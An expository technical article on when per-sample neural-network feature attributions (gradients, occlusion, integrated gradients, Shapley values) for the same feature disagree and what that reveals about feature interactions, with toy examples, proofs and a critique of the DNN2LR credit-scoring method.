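# When a neural network's per-sample attributions for the same feature disagree, and what the disagreement indicates

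## Attributions for single samples and what it means for them to agree

A feature attribution is a number that describes how much one input contributed to one of a model's predictions. Attributions are especially popular for neural networks because these compute predictions through so many intermediate steps that nobody can find the reasons for a prediction by reading the weights. If a network predicts that a loan applicant has a 30% chance of defaulting, an attribution method divides that result among income, occupation, existing debts and the other inputs. The division applies only to that applicant. For another applicant with the same occupation, the same method and network can give occupation a different attribution, possibly with the opposite sign.

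Since 2019, a few papers on tabular data, much of it about credit, have interpreted such differences as a sign that the network combines occupation with another feature in its hidden layers. How well this interpretation holds depends a good deal on the attribution method and on which of the network's outputs the attributions explain.

### The network, its inputs and its output

A sample is one input to the network, such as one loan applicant or one sentence. In tabular data, each column is a feature field (occupation, region, monthly income), and a feature is a value in that field (occupation = teacher). Each sample has one feature from each field.

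Neural networks compute with numbers, so they must convert a category such as "teacher" into numbers first. *xDeepInt* (2023), a paper on predicting clicks, describes how most deep networks for such data first map the sparse categorical features and the continuous ones onto a low-dimensional space, then stack the resulting vectors and feed them to the layers above. The vector for a category is its embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights, and afterwards every teacher enters the network as the same short list of numbers. If two teachers get different attributions for their occupation, the embedding can't be the cause, since they share it.

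The stacked vectors then pass through the hidden layers. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers below it, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces a negative number by zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

At the top, a network for a yes-or-no question computes a single number z, the logit, which can take any value. A sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

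p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), or equivalently z = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit is therefore the logarithm of the odds. *DeRisk* (2023), which uses official credit reports from the People's Bank of China, formulates credit risk prediction as learning a function from an applicant's credit information to the probability of default, a score between 0 and 1. An attribution can explain either that probability or the logit from which it is computed. This choice of output scale is easy to overlook. Raising the logit by 1 increases the probability by about 23 percentage points if the logit started at 0 (from 50% to about 73%), but by only about 3 points if it started at 3 (from 95.3% to 98.2%).

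### Five ways to score a feature

A toy model makes the methods easier to compare. Let x₁ be 1 for a self-employed applicant and 0 otherwise, let x₂ be 1 for an applicant who already has a loan and 0 otherwise, and let the logit be

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

Applicant A is self-employed and has no loan, so the logit is 1. Applicant B is self-employed and has a loan, so the logit is 4. How much did being self-employed contribute in each case?

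The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes:

gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

In the toy model this is 1 + 2x₂ for the first feature, which gives 1 for applicant A and 3 for applicant B. (The derivative treats x₁ as if it could move a little way off 1. No applicant is slightly less than self-employed, but the formula accepts fractions all the same, and so does a network.)

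A gradient measures sensitivity and ignores how much of the feature is present. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

aᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

For a categorical feature, the embedding vector replaces xᵢ. The derivative is then also a vector, and the attribution is the dot product of the two.

Occlusion dispenses with derivatives. It replaces the feature by a fixed baseline value, written xᵢ′, and records the drop in the output:

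oᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′)

With a baseline of 0, applicant A's logit falls from 1 to 0 and applicant B's falls from 4 to 1, so the scores are again 1 and 3. For a real categorical field, someone has to choose a baseline, such as a vector of zeros, the average embedding, or the most common category, and the scores depend on that choice.

Integrated gradients also uses a baseline, but moves every feature there at once. It follows the straight line from a baseline sample x′ to the actual sample x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance the feature travelled. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, give the formula, which they take from Sundararajan and colleagues:

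φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the sample. The method satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′). Choosing a baseline is a practical difficulty here too. When a single baseline is hard to justify, Janizek and colleagues average over several from the training set.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. The features are the players. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and all the others sit at the baseline. The attribution of feature i is its average contribution on joining, over all the orders in which the d features could arrive:

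φᵢ(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. With two features there are two orders. For applicant B, adding self-employment first raises the logit from 0 to 1, and adding it after the loan raises the logit from 1 to 4. Its attribution is the average of these increases, 1 and 3, which is 2. With fifty features there are more than a thousand trillion sets, and Janizek and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample of the sets.

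The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all rely on backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network. One backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every input, and integrated gradients repeats this pass at several points along the line from the baseline to the input. Occlusion and Shapley values rely on perturbation, which means changing the inputs, running the network again and comparing the outputs. Perturbation doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it usually requires many more runs as the number of features grows.

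| Attribution for "self-employed" | Computed by | Applicant A (no loan) | Applicant B (loan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | backpropagation | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | backpropagation | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion, baseline 0 | perturbation | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | backpropagation | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | perturbation | 1 | 2 |

All five methods score the same feature differently for the two applicants. The methods' scores for applicant B differ because of the term 2x₁x₂, which adds 2 to the logit only when both features are present. Occlusion includes the whole 2 in the scores for both self-employment and the loan, so applicant B's two occlusion scores add up to 6, although the logit rose by only 4 from the baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each feature half of the extra 2, so their scores add up to 4.

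### Additive functions and interactions

A function is additive when it is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature only:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

The terms can be as curved as they like. What the definition excludes is a term that needs two features at once. An interaction is a departure from additivity: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For two features, a simple calculation with four outputs detects it:

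f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This four-point contrast is zero for every additive function. Without the product term, the toy model would give 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. With it, the result is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, which is the part of the logit that neither feature produces alone.

Interactions between words are common in language. Janizek and colleagues compare two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained transformer, rates the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence, and they find a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", even though "bad" is a negative word. A convolutional network that they trained from scratch rates the same sentence negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions are mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". They also define a feature's main effect as its attribution minus its interactions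 with all other features, so the main effect equals the attribution when a feature has no interactions.

Whether a model contains an interaction depends on the output scale, so a claim that "the network makes these features interact" is incomplete without the scale. For example, a model whose logit is x₁ + x₂ is additive on the logit scale, and the contrast is zero. On the probability scale, the four outputs are 88.1%, 73.1%, 73.1% and 50%, and the sigmoid has introduced an interaction, with a contrast of about −8 percentage points.

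### Agreement across samples

Two attributions agree when they are equal and belong to the same feature value in different samples. In symbols, for two samples x and y:

if xᵢ = yᵢ, then aᵢ(x) = aᵢ(y)

The method, the trained model, the baseline and the output scale stay fixed, and only the other features may change. In the toy model, each of the five methods gives "self-employed" different attributions for the two applicants. Without the product term, every method gives the feature an attribution of 1 for both applicants.

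The condition that the feature have the same value in both samples matters because attributions can match even when the values differ. Janizek and colleagues study a network that represents XOR, with a large output when exactly one of two binary features is on. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives identical attributions to the sample with both features on and the sample with both off. This doesn't count as agreement, because each feature is on in one sample and off in the other. The relevant comparison is between the two samples that have the first feature on. If XOR is the function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the first feature's attributions in those samples disagree, because they are 1 when the second feature is off and 0 when it is on.

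Comparing different values causes trouble even where no second feature is involved. Suppose the logit is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂

where x₁ is the applicant's debt in tens of thousands. The function is additive. For a debt of 1 the gradient is 2, and for a debt of 3 it is 6; occlusion with a baseline of 0 gives 1 and 9. An analyst who pooled the two applicants would see a large spread in the attributions for debt and might go looking for the feature that interacts with it. There isn't one. The spread comes from own curvature, the change in a feature's effect with its own value. Among applicants who all have a debt of 3 the gradient is 6 for everybody, whatever x₂ may be.

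Gradient times input can differ between samples even when the function is linear. If f = 2x₁, the gradient is 2 for every applicant, but gradient times input is 2 for a debt of 1 and 6 for a debt of 3, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the input. Categorical fields avoid these problems because applicants in the same category, such as teachers, have the same embedding. Continuous fields are harder to compare because hardly any two applicants owe exactly the same amount. Grouping debts into ranges brings back some of the effect of the feature's own curvature. Between debts of 2.9 and 3.1, for example, a gradient of 2x₁ still runs from 5.8 to 6.2.

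Agreement across samples is also different from agreement between methods. For applicant B, occlusion gives self-employment an attribution of 3, and integrated gradients gives it 2. The model and the sample are the same, and neither value is an error. The methods divide the joint effect differently, so a comparison between applicants has to use the same method for each.

Attributions for a feature can also disagree between training runs, even when they agree across samples within each run. A network retrained on the same data from different random weights can learn a different function. Suppose two features always have the same value in the training samples. Then 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ fit those samples equally well, and training might arrive at any of them. When the first feature is on, occlusion gives it a score of 2 in the first model, 0 in the second and 1 in the third. But each model is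 additive, so within each one the score is the same for every sample that has the feature.

### Where the question comes from

Interest in disagreement across samples began with the practical aim of building better simple models. Logistic regression, the traditional tool of credit scoring, has an additive logit, so it captures an interaction only if somebody adds a cross feature, an extra input such as "self-employed and already has a loan". "Automatically Learning Feature Crossing from Model Interpretation for Tabular Data", a manuscript submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), proposed a method called CrossGO that looked for useful crosses in a neural network's inconsistent attributions. It was rejected with three ratings of 3, compared with an average of 3.42 for rejected papers, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2020 OpenReview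 Data*. A 2020 preprint returned to the idea under the name DNN2LR (deep neural network to logistic regression) and explicitly claimed that feature interactions in the hidden layers cause the inconsistency. A second preprint, *DNN2LR* (2021), applied the method to credit scoring, where lenders need models that are both accurate and globally interpretable. Liu, Liu and colleagues published the work in November 2021 as *Mining Cross Features for Financial Credit Risk Assessment*, in the proceedings of CIKM '21, the ACM International Conference on Information and Knowledge Management.

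## Why an interaction makes attributions differ, and when the reverse holds

The claim that interactions in the hidden layers cause the inconsistency rests on a short argument, Lemma 1 in the 2020 preprint of *DNN2LR*. The paper computes attributions as gradient times input, with an embedding as the input. According to the lemma, if a feature field interacts nonlinearly with other fields in the hidden layers, features from that field will have inconsistent attributions in different samples.

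The argument works through an example. Suppose that the network's output is the dot product of the embeddings of two fields:

ŷ = e₁ · e₂

The derivative of ŷ with respect to e₁ is e₂, the second field's embedding, so the first field's attribution is e₂ · e₁. Suppose the first field is occupation, and "teacher" has the embedding (1, 2). If the second field is region, with (1, 0) for north and (0, 1) for south, then "teacher" gets an attribution of 1 in the north and 2 in the south. Both samples have the same embedding for "teacher", but its weight differs because in this network the weight is the region's embedding.

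The 2021 version of *DNN2LR*, on credit scoring, repeats the example and presents the result as proven. But one product of embeddings can't establish a claim about every interaction, and the general claim is false as it stands. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² x₂

The two features interact, but the gradient for x₁, 2(x₁ − 1)x₂, is 0 at x₁ = 1 for every value of x₂. If every sample in the data has x₁ = 1, the attributions for x₁ agree exactly. Janizek and colleagues describe a similar problem in their XOR network, whose output is flat around all the samples, so derivatives at the samples miss the interaction. An interaction makes the gradients differ for some value of the feature, but the data may not contain that value.

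### Reasoning from disagreement to interaction

*DNN2LR* relies on the converse of Lemma 1 by inferring an interaction from a disagreement. It scores how far a feature's attribution in one sample lies from that feature's average, keeps the highest scores (the top 0.1% to 10%, depending on the setting), and treats each of those features as having interacted with others in the hidden layers. Even if Lemma 1 is always true, this inference could fail when something other than an interaction makes attributions differ.

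What supports the inference is a remark that follows the example in the same paper. If there is no interaction, the output is additive:

ŷ = P₁(e₁) + P₂(e₂) + …

When the function is additive, the derivative with respect to e₁ involves only P₁. The attribution of the first field therefore depends only on e₁, and every teacher gets the same attribution for being a teacher. So if the attributions disagree, the function isn't additive, which is the conclusion the method needs. The paper credits this conclusion to the lemma, but it follows from the remark, which takes one line to prove.

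The remark's assumption is also stronger than necessary. For attributions of occupation to agree across samples, occupation must not interact with the other fields, but income and debt can interact freely with each other. The exact result depends only on whether the feature being attributed interacts with any of the others.

### The exact version

Write r for all the features other than feature i, so that the function is f(xᵢ, r). Suppose that the domain is a box, meaning that each feature has a range and every combination of values within those ranges is a possible input. Then the gradient for feature i is independent of the other features if and only if f splits into a term in xᵢ and a term in the rest:

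f(xᵢ, r) = g(xᵢ) + h(r)

One direction is immediate. If f splits, then differentiating with respect to xᵢ removes h(r) and leaves g′(xᵢ), which doesn't depend on r.

For the other direction, suppose that the gradient is some function γ(xᵢ) whatever r may be. Choose any fixed value c for feature i, and integrate the gradient from c to xᵢ while r stays the same:

f(xᵢ, r) − f(c, r) = ∫ γ(t) dt, for t from c to xᵢ

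The right-hand side doesn't contain r, so it is a function of xᵢ alone. If we call it g(xᵢ) and write h(r) for f(c, r), the split follows.

The integral passes through every value between c and xᵢ, so the domain must contain all of those values, which a box guarantees. If x₁ could instead lie only between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, f could equal 0 on the lower range and x₂ on the upper one. The gradient for x₁ would then be 0 for every sample, even though moving x₁ from 1 to 2 changes f by x₂. Inferring from agreement that there is no interaction therefore requires the box, while inferring an interaction from disagreement requires only differentiation and also works on domains with gaps.

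A more familiar criterion uses second derivatives. Khoo, Low and Bressan (2023), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, state that a function splits additively between two groups of inputs if and only if its mixed partial derivatives across the groups are zero. A short proof in *Optimal value functions for weakly coupled systems* (2011) shows how this criterion relates to disagreement. With the remaining features held fixed,

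∂₁f(x₁, x₂) − ∂₁f(x₁, 0) = ∫ ∂₁₂f(x₁, s) ds, for s from 0 to x₂

Here ∂₁f is the gradient for x₁, and ∂₁₂f is the mixed partial derivative. The left-hand side is the disagreement between the gradients of two samples that share x₁ and differ in x₂. It equals the integral of the mixed partial derivative over x₂ from one sample to the other. Integrating again over x₁ gives the four-point contrast.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. As Janizek and colleagues point out, methods that rely on second derivatives therefore detect no interactions in these networks. Gradients can still differ between samples. For f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and x₁ = 0.5, the gradient for x₁ is 0 when x₂ = 0 and 1 when x₂ = 1. The gradient changes only at the kink, where the second derivative doesn't exist. The proof with first derivatives covers such functions,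 because a continuous, piecewise linear function is the integral of its slope.

A trained network's mixed partial derivative is also rarely exactly zero, even if the function it was trained to approximate is additive. Khoo and colleagues built 3,744 functions, some additive and some not, trained a small network on each, and compared each network's mixed partial derivative with a small threshold. Likewise, agreement between attributions in a real network has to mean agreement within some tolerance.

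### What the comparison has to hold fixed

The theorem compares gradients at the same value of xᵢ. When xᵢ differs between samples, the function's curvature in xᵢ can make the gradients differ even without an interaction, as in the squared-debt example.

The theorem also applies to one function at a time, and a model's logit and its probability are different functions. The network in *DNN2LR* ends in a sigmoid, and the paper defines its attributions as derivatives of the prediction. Taken literally, that definition means that disagreeing attributions establish an interaction on the probability scale, which can occur even when the logit is additive.

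Numerical error can also make attributions differ. Gradients and occlusion scores are exact apart from rounding, but integrated gradients and Shapley values are usually estimates. Their error can vary between samples, so attributions that should be equal can come out slightly different. Occasionally there is no exact value to estimate. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and a sample at (1, 1). Integrated gradients is undefined in this case because the straight line between the two points runs entirely along the function's kink.

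Finally, the samples must contain enough combinations of feature values. A single pair of samples can demonstrate an interaction, but agreement is evidence only about the combinations compared. If all the self-employed applicants in a data set also have loans, their attributions for self-employment can't show whether having a loan changes that feature's effect.

### Occlusion and the four-point contrast

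Occlusion makes the same point without calculus. Let samples x and y share the value a of feature i. Write r for the other features of x, s for the other features of y, and b for the baseline value of feature i. The difference between their attributions is

oᵢ(x) − oᵢ(y) = [f(a, r) − f(b, r)] − [f(a, s) − f(b, s)]

= f(a, r) − f(b, r) − f(a, s) + f(b, s)

This is a four-point contrast in which feature i moves between a and b, and the remaining features move together between r and s. If f splits into g(xᵢ) + h(r), the contrast is g(a) − g(b) − g(a) + g(b) = 0. A nonzero contrast therefore proves that f contains an interaction between feature i and at least one of the remaining features. The proof requires four outputs and no derivatives, so it works for ReLU networks and categorical features.

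Khoo and colleagues present the same calculation as a rectangle with one group of inputs along each side. The outputs at one pair of opposite corners must have the same sum as the outputs at the other pair. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) applies the calculation to two individual features and describes it as the discrete equivalent of a second derivative.

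When one side of the interaction is a whole block of features, the contrast narrows the search for the partner to the features in which the two samples differ, but doesn't identify it. If we turn y into x by changing those features one at a time, the occlusion score of feature i goes from oᵢ(y) to oᵢ(x). Because these scores differ, at least one step must change the score, and the feature changed in that step interacts with i. If the samples differ in only one other feature, that feature is the partner. If they differ in twenty, it could be any of them, or several, and changing them in a different order can give a different answer. For example, if the logit contains x₁x₂x₃ and both x₂ and x₃ go from 0 to 1, the attribution for x₁ changes only at the second step, whichever feature is changed last. Identifying partners systematically requires methods designed for that purpose.

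Two interactions can also cancel each other. If f = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ and both x₂ and x₃ go from 0 to 1, the contrast for x₁ is 0, although x₁ interacts with both.

### A worked example

Consider a function with one interaction and one curved term:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + x₃²

The samples A = (1, 0, 1), B = (1, 1, 1) and C = (1, 1, 2) have outputs of 3, 6 and 9. The baseline is zero for every feature. The attributions, in the same order, are as follows.

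| Attribution | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 4 |
| Occlusion | 2, 5, 5 | 0, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 3.5, 3.5 | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Shapley value | 2, 3.5, 3.5 | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1, 4 |

All three samples have x₁ = 1, so their attributions for x₁ are comparable. A and B disagree under every method, and they differ only in x₂, so x₂ is the feature that interacts with x₁. Their occlusion scores differ by 3, which is the four-point contrast between x₁ and x₂. The scores for A and C also differ by 3, but these samples differ in both x₂ and x₃, so we can't tell from those two scores alone which feature is responsible.

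B and C agree on x₁. This doesn't clear x₁ of interactions, because x₂ is the same in both samples.

The column for x₂ can mislead in a similar way. Its gradient is 3x₁, which equals 3 in all three samples because x₁ is the same in each. Anyone who relied on these gradients would conclude that x₁ has an interaction and x₂ has none, which is impossible because the two features interact with each other. The occlusion scores for x₂ do vary, from 0 to 3, but x₂ is 0 in A and 1 in B, so the scores don't compare samples with equal values of x₂.

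The gradient for x₃ is 2 in B and 4 in C. The value of x₃ also differs, from 1 in B to 2 in C. Because the gradient is 2x₃, the difference in gradients comes entirely from the function's curvature in x₃, with no interaction involved.

### How each method shares out an interaction

In sample B, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give x₁ a score of 3.5, which is the 2 it contributes alone plus half of the 3 it produces together with x₂. Integrated gradients averages the gradient for x₁ along the straight line from the baseline to B. At a fraction α of the way along, every feature is at α of its final value, so the gradient is 2 + 3α, which averages 3.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. Shapley values average the increase from adding x₁ before x₂, which is 2, and the increase from adding it after x₂, which is 5, as in the toy model.

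The equal split under integrated gradients is a special case. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that a function has a unique decomposition into a part for each group of features, which they call synergies, and that attribution methods differ in how they distribute them. They also show that, under a continuity condition, what a gradient-based method does with monomials such as x₁²x₂ determines what it does with all analytic functions, meaning functions that equal a power series. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the calculation for one monomial is short. The first feature's attribution for x₁ᵐx₂ⁿ is

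x₁ × ∫ m(αx₁)ᵐ⁻¹(αx₂)ⁿ dα = [m / (m + n)] × x₁ᵐx₂ⁿ, for α from 0 to 1

Each feature thus receives a share proportional to its exponent. For x₁²x₂ at the point (1, 1), x₁ gets 2/3 and x₂ gets 1/3. The Shapley value gives each 1/2, because it only uses points where every feature is at either its baseline or its actual value, and x₁² equals x₁ at those points.

The two methods give the same attributions for multilinear functions, which are linear in each feature when the others are fixed. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) extends this result to a more general setting. In the worked example, x₃² isn't multilinear, but both methods assign all of it to x₃ because it involves no other feature.

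Disagreement still implies an interaction when the attributions come from integrated gradients or Shapley values. If f splits into g(xᵢ) + h(r), integrated gradients integrates g′ from the baseline value xᵢ′ to xᵢ, and each step in the Shapley average adds g(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ′). Both methods therefore give g(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ′) in every sample with the same xᵢ. However, they shrink the gap between A and B from 3 to 1.5, so a threshold that suits occlusion scores may be too high for Shapley values.

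Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, compare these shares in one scheme. They use the function

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

with independent features that average zero. Occlusion, which they classify as a full effect, gives x₁ the whole of both interaction terms. The Shapley value, a partial effect, gives it half of x₁x₂ and a third of x₁x₂x₃. A pure effect, which is the change in output when x₁ joins a baseline with nothing else present, gives it neither.

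Comparing pure effects across samples cannot reveal interactions, because a feature's pure effect depends only on xᵢ and the baseline and is therefore the same for all samples that share xᵢ. In the worked example, the pure effect of x₁ is f(1, 0, 0) − f(0, 0, 0) = 2 for all three samples, even though x₁ interacts with x₂.

Fumagalli and colleagues also find a case where the shares of interactions change an attribution's sign. A language model trained on film reviews scores the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at about 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. Although the pure effect of "but" is negative, its Shapley value is positive because it includes shares of the word's strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

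### Shapley values in general

Functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance) extends this accounting to any number of features. It writes f as a constant, a main effect for each feature, and an interaction term for each larger group:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

For a group S, the term f_S is the output when only the features in S are present, minus the terms for all smaller groups within S. With a zero baseline, the worked example is already a sum of these terms. Its main effects are 2x₁ and x₃², and its only interaction term is 3x₁x₂.

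Each feature's Shapley value is an equal share of every term to which the feature belongs:

φᵢ(x) = Σ f_S(x) / |S|, over all groups S that contain i

When features are added one at a time, the term f_S enters the output when the last member of S is added, and that feature gets the credit for it. Each of the |S| members comes last equally often across all possible orders, so on average each gets an equal share of f_S. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) proves this for a single fixed baseline, which requires no assumptions about how the features are distributed. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) notes that the result holds for any decomposition of f into such terms, provided that the value of a group is the sum of the terms whose features all belong to it.

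With this formula it is easy to see what disagreement between Shapley values consists of. For two samples x and y that share xᵢ, the main effect fᵢ(xᵢ) is the same and cancels:

φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(y) = Σ [f_S(x) − f_S(y)] / |S|, over groups S that contain i and at least one other feature

Only interaction terms remain, and several of them can cancel for a particular pair of samples. With a single baseline, however, they can't cancel for every combination of feature values. If all features except i and j are at their baseline values, the only terms left in φᵢ are fᵢ and half of fᵢⱼ, so an interaction between the two shows up as soon as xⱼ moves away from its baseline. If all the pairwise terms are zero, the same argument applies to groups of three, and then to larger groups.

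Many programs remove a feature by averaging over its possible values instead of setting it to a fixed baseline. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish two versions of this average. In the marginal version, the removed features vary as they do in the data, regardless of the values of the remaining features. In the conditional version, they vary as they do among samples with those remaining values. If the features are independent, the two averages are the same. The terms of the decomposition are then uncorrelated, and Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that splitting each term equally among its features gives the values that SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, defines through conditional averages.

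To see the effect of averaging in the worked example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that all three features are independent. The main effect of x₁ = 1 is now 1.75, and the interaction term is

f₁₂ = 3(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

which equals −0.75 in sample A and 0.75 in sample B. Half of it goes to x₁, so its Shapley values are 1.375 and 2.125. The disagreement has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.75 because the point of comparison is now an average applicant, so to speak, who already has half of x₁. Its source is still the product term.

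Credit data seldom satisfy the independence assumption. The marginal version doesn't need it here, because if f is additive, averaging over the removed features turns their terms into constants, and feature i always receives gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ. However, it requires running the network on combinations of values that are rare or absent in the data. The conditional version does depend on independence. Fumagalli and colleagues show that with correlated features it produces a nonzero interaction term even for a linear function, so Shapley values can disagree without any interaction in the network.

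A generalised functional ANOVA for dependent features requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its features. Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit form for continuous features on a box where the probability density stays above some positive minimum, and *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) covers categorical features. In the continuous case the decomposition is unique. An additive function meets the requirement once each of its terms is shifted to average zero, so its interaction terms must be zero. Attributions that split each term equally among its features therefore agree across samples whenever the function is additive, even if income and debt are correlated. On the data sets and models they tested, Ferrere and colleagues found that main effects and pairwise interactions often accounted for most of the variance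 in the output.

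## What disagreement does and does not reveal about the hidden layers

If a feature's gradient differs between samples that share that feature's value, the network's function isn't additive. *DNN2LR* goes further and attributes the difference to interactions in the hidden layers. Following a gradient through a ReLU network helps show how much it can reveal about those layers.

### Gates

A ReLU unit either passes on its weighted sum unchanged or outputs zero. For any one sample, it therefore acts as a gate that multiplies the sum by 1 (on) or by 0 (off). Take a network with one hidden layer, where wⱼᵢ is the weight from feature i to unit j, and aⱼ is the weight from unit j to the logit. The gradient is

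∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ sⱼ(x) wⱼᵢ

where sⱼ(x) is 1 if unit j is on for sample x and 0 if it is off. In deeper networks, a set of gates sits between each weight matrix and the next. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) writes a network without biases as such a product. Apart from a scaling constant, it is

f(x) = aᵀ Σᴸ(x) Wᴸ … Σ¹(x) W¹ x

Each Σ is a diagonal matrix with a one or zero on the diagonal for each gate in that layer. Dropping the final x leaves the gradient. The weights are the same for every sample, so two samples' gradients can differ only if their gates differ.

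Samples with the same gates lie in the same polytope, a flat-sided region of the input space. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains that the network applies the same affine function (a linear function plus a constant) to every input in that region. *DNN2LR* describes a deep network in this sense as a combination of many linear classifiers.

*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) notes that in a network without biases, multiplying every input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The gradient-times-input attributions of all the features therefore add up to the output, which they generally don't in networks with biases.

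All of this applies to attributions for the logit. The gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p), and that factor changes whenever any feature changes the prediction. Attributions for the probability therefore disagree across samples even in logistic regression, which has no hidden layers.

### Two small networks

Consider two networks with two hidden units each:

f = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

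g = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(−x₁ − x₂)

In both networks, both hidden units receive both features. With x₁ fixed at 0.5, changing x₂ has the following effects.

| Network | x₂ | Left-hand unit | Right-hand unit | Gradient for x₁ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | on | off | 1 | 0.5 |
| f | 1 | on | on | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.5 |
| g | 1 | on | off | 1 | 1.5 |
| g | −1 | off | on | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | −0.5 |

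In f, raising x₂ turns on the right-hand unit and changes the sign of the gradient for x₁, so the two features interact. Because the output is 0.5 in both samples, the outputs alone don't show this interaction.

In g, both gates switch, but the gradient stays the same. When x₁ + x₂ is positive, the left-hand unit outputs it unchanged. When it is negative, the right-hand unit outputs its negative, and the minus sign in front restores the original sign. So g equals x₁ + x₂, an additive function. *Gradient representations in ReLU networks as similarity functions* (2021) distinguishes activation regions, where the gates are the same, from linear regions, where the linear function is the same. The network g has two activation regions, one on each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, but only one linear region.

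The gradient exactly at a switch depends on a convention. According to *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020), common differentiation software returns 0 for the derivative of ReLU at 0. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, both weighted sums in g are 0, so the software returns a gradient of 0 instead of 1. This differs from the gradient at other inputs even though g is additive. The choice of convention can also hide an interaction. If x₁ = 1, the software's gradients for f are 1 at x₂ = 0 and −1 at x₂ = 1. If a unit counted as on when its sum is exactly 0, both gradients would be −1. Such ties should be rare with the uneven decimal weights that training produces, but they come up easily in hand-made examples with round numbers.

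### Where features must meet

Mixing features in hidden units is necessary for an interaction but not sufficient. The network g mixes features in its hidden units, yet they don't interact. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) proves that features can interact only if they have paths to a common hidden unit.

Suppose that no hidden unit depends on both x₁ and x₂. The output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. Some of these units don't depend on x₁, and the rest don't depend on x₂. The output is therefore a function without x₁ plus a function without x₂, so the two features don't interact. The gates lead to the same result, because x₂ can change the gradient for x₁ only by switching a gate on a path from x₁ to the output, and the unit with that gate receives both features.

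On its own, the theorem excludes very little. A trained network seldom has weights of exactly zero, so nearly every pair of features meets somewhere. Tsang and colleagues therefore rank the pairs by a score, in a method they call Neural Interaction Detection. For unit j in the first hidden layer, the score of features 1 and 2 is

ωⱼ = zⱼ × min(|wⱼ₁|, |wⱼ₂|)

and the pair's total is the sum over all the units in that layer. The factor zⱼ measures how much unit j can influence the output. It is the product of the weight matrices above the first layer, with every weight replaced by its absolute value. Since a gate is never more than 1, zⱼ is an upper bound on the size of the output's gradient with respect to unit j.

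The score uses the smaller of the two incoming weights because a unit with a weight of 5 on income and 0.01 on region can hardly combine the two features, and raising the 5 to 10 wouldn't help much. To support this choice, Tsang and colleagues fit the best quadratic approximation to a single ReLU unit with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The coefficient of x₁x₂ is almost proportional to the smaller weight, and the ratio between them varies by less than 20%.

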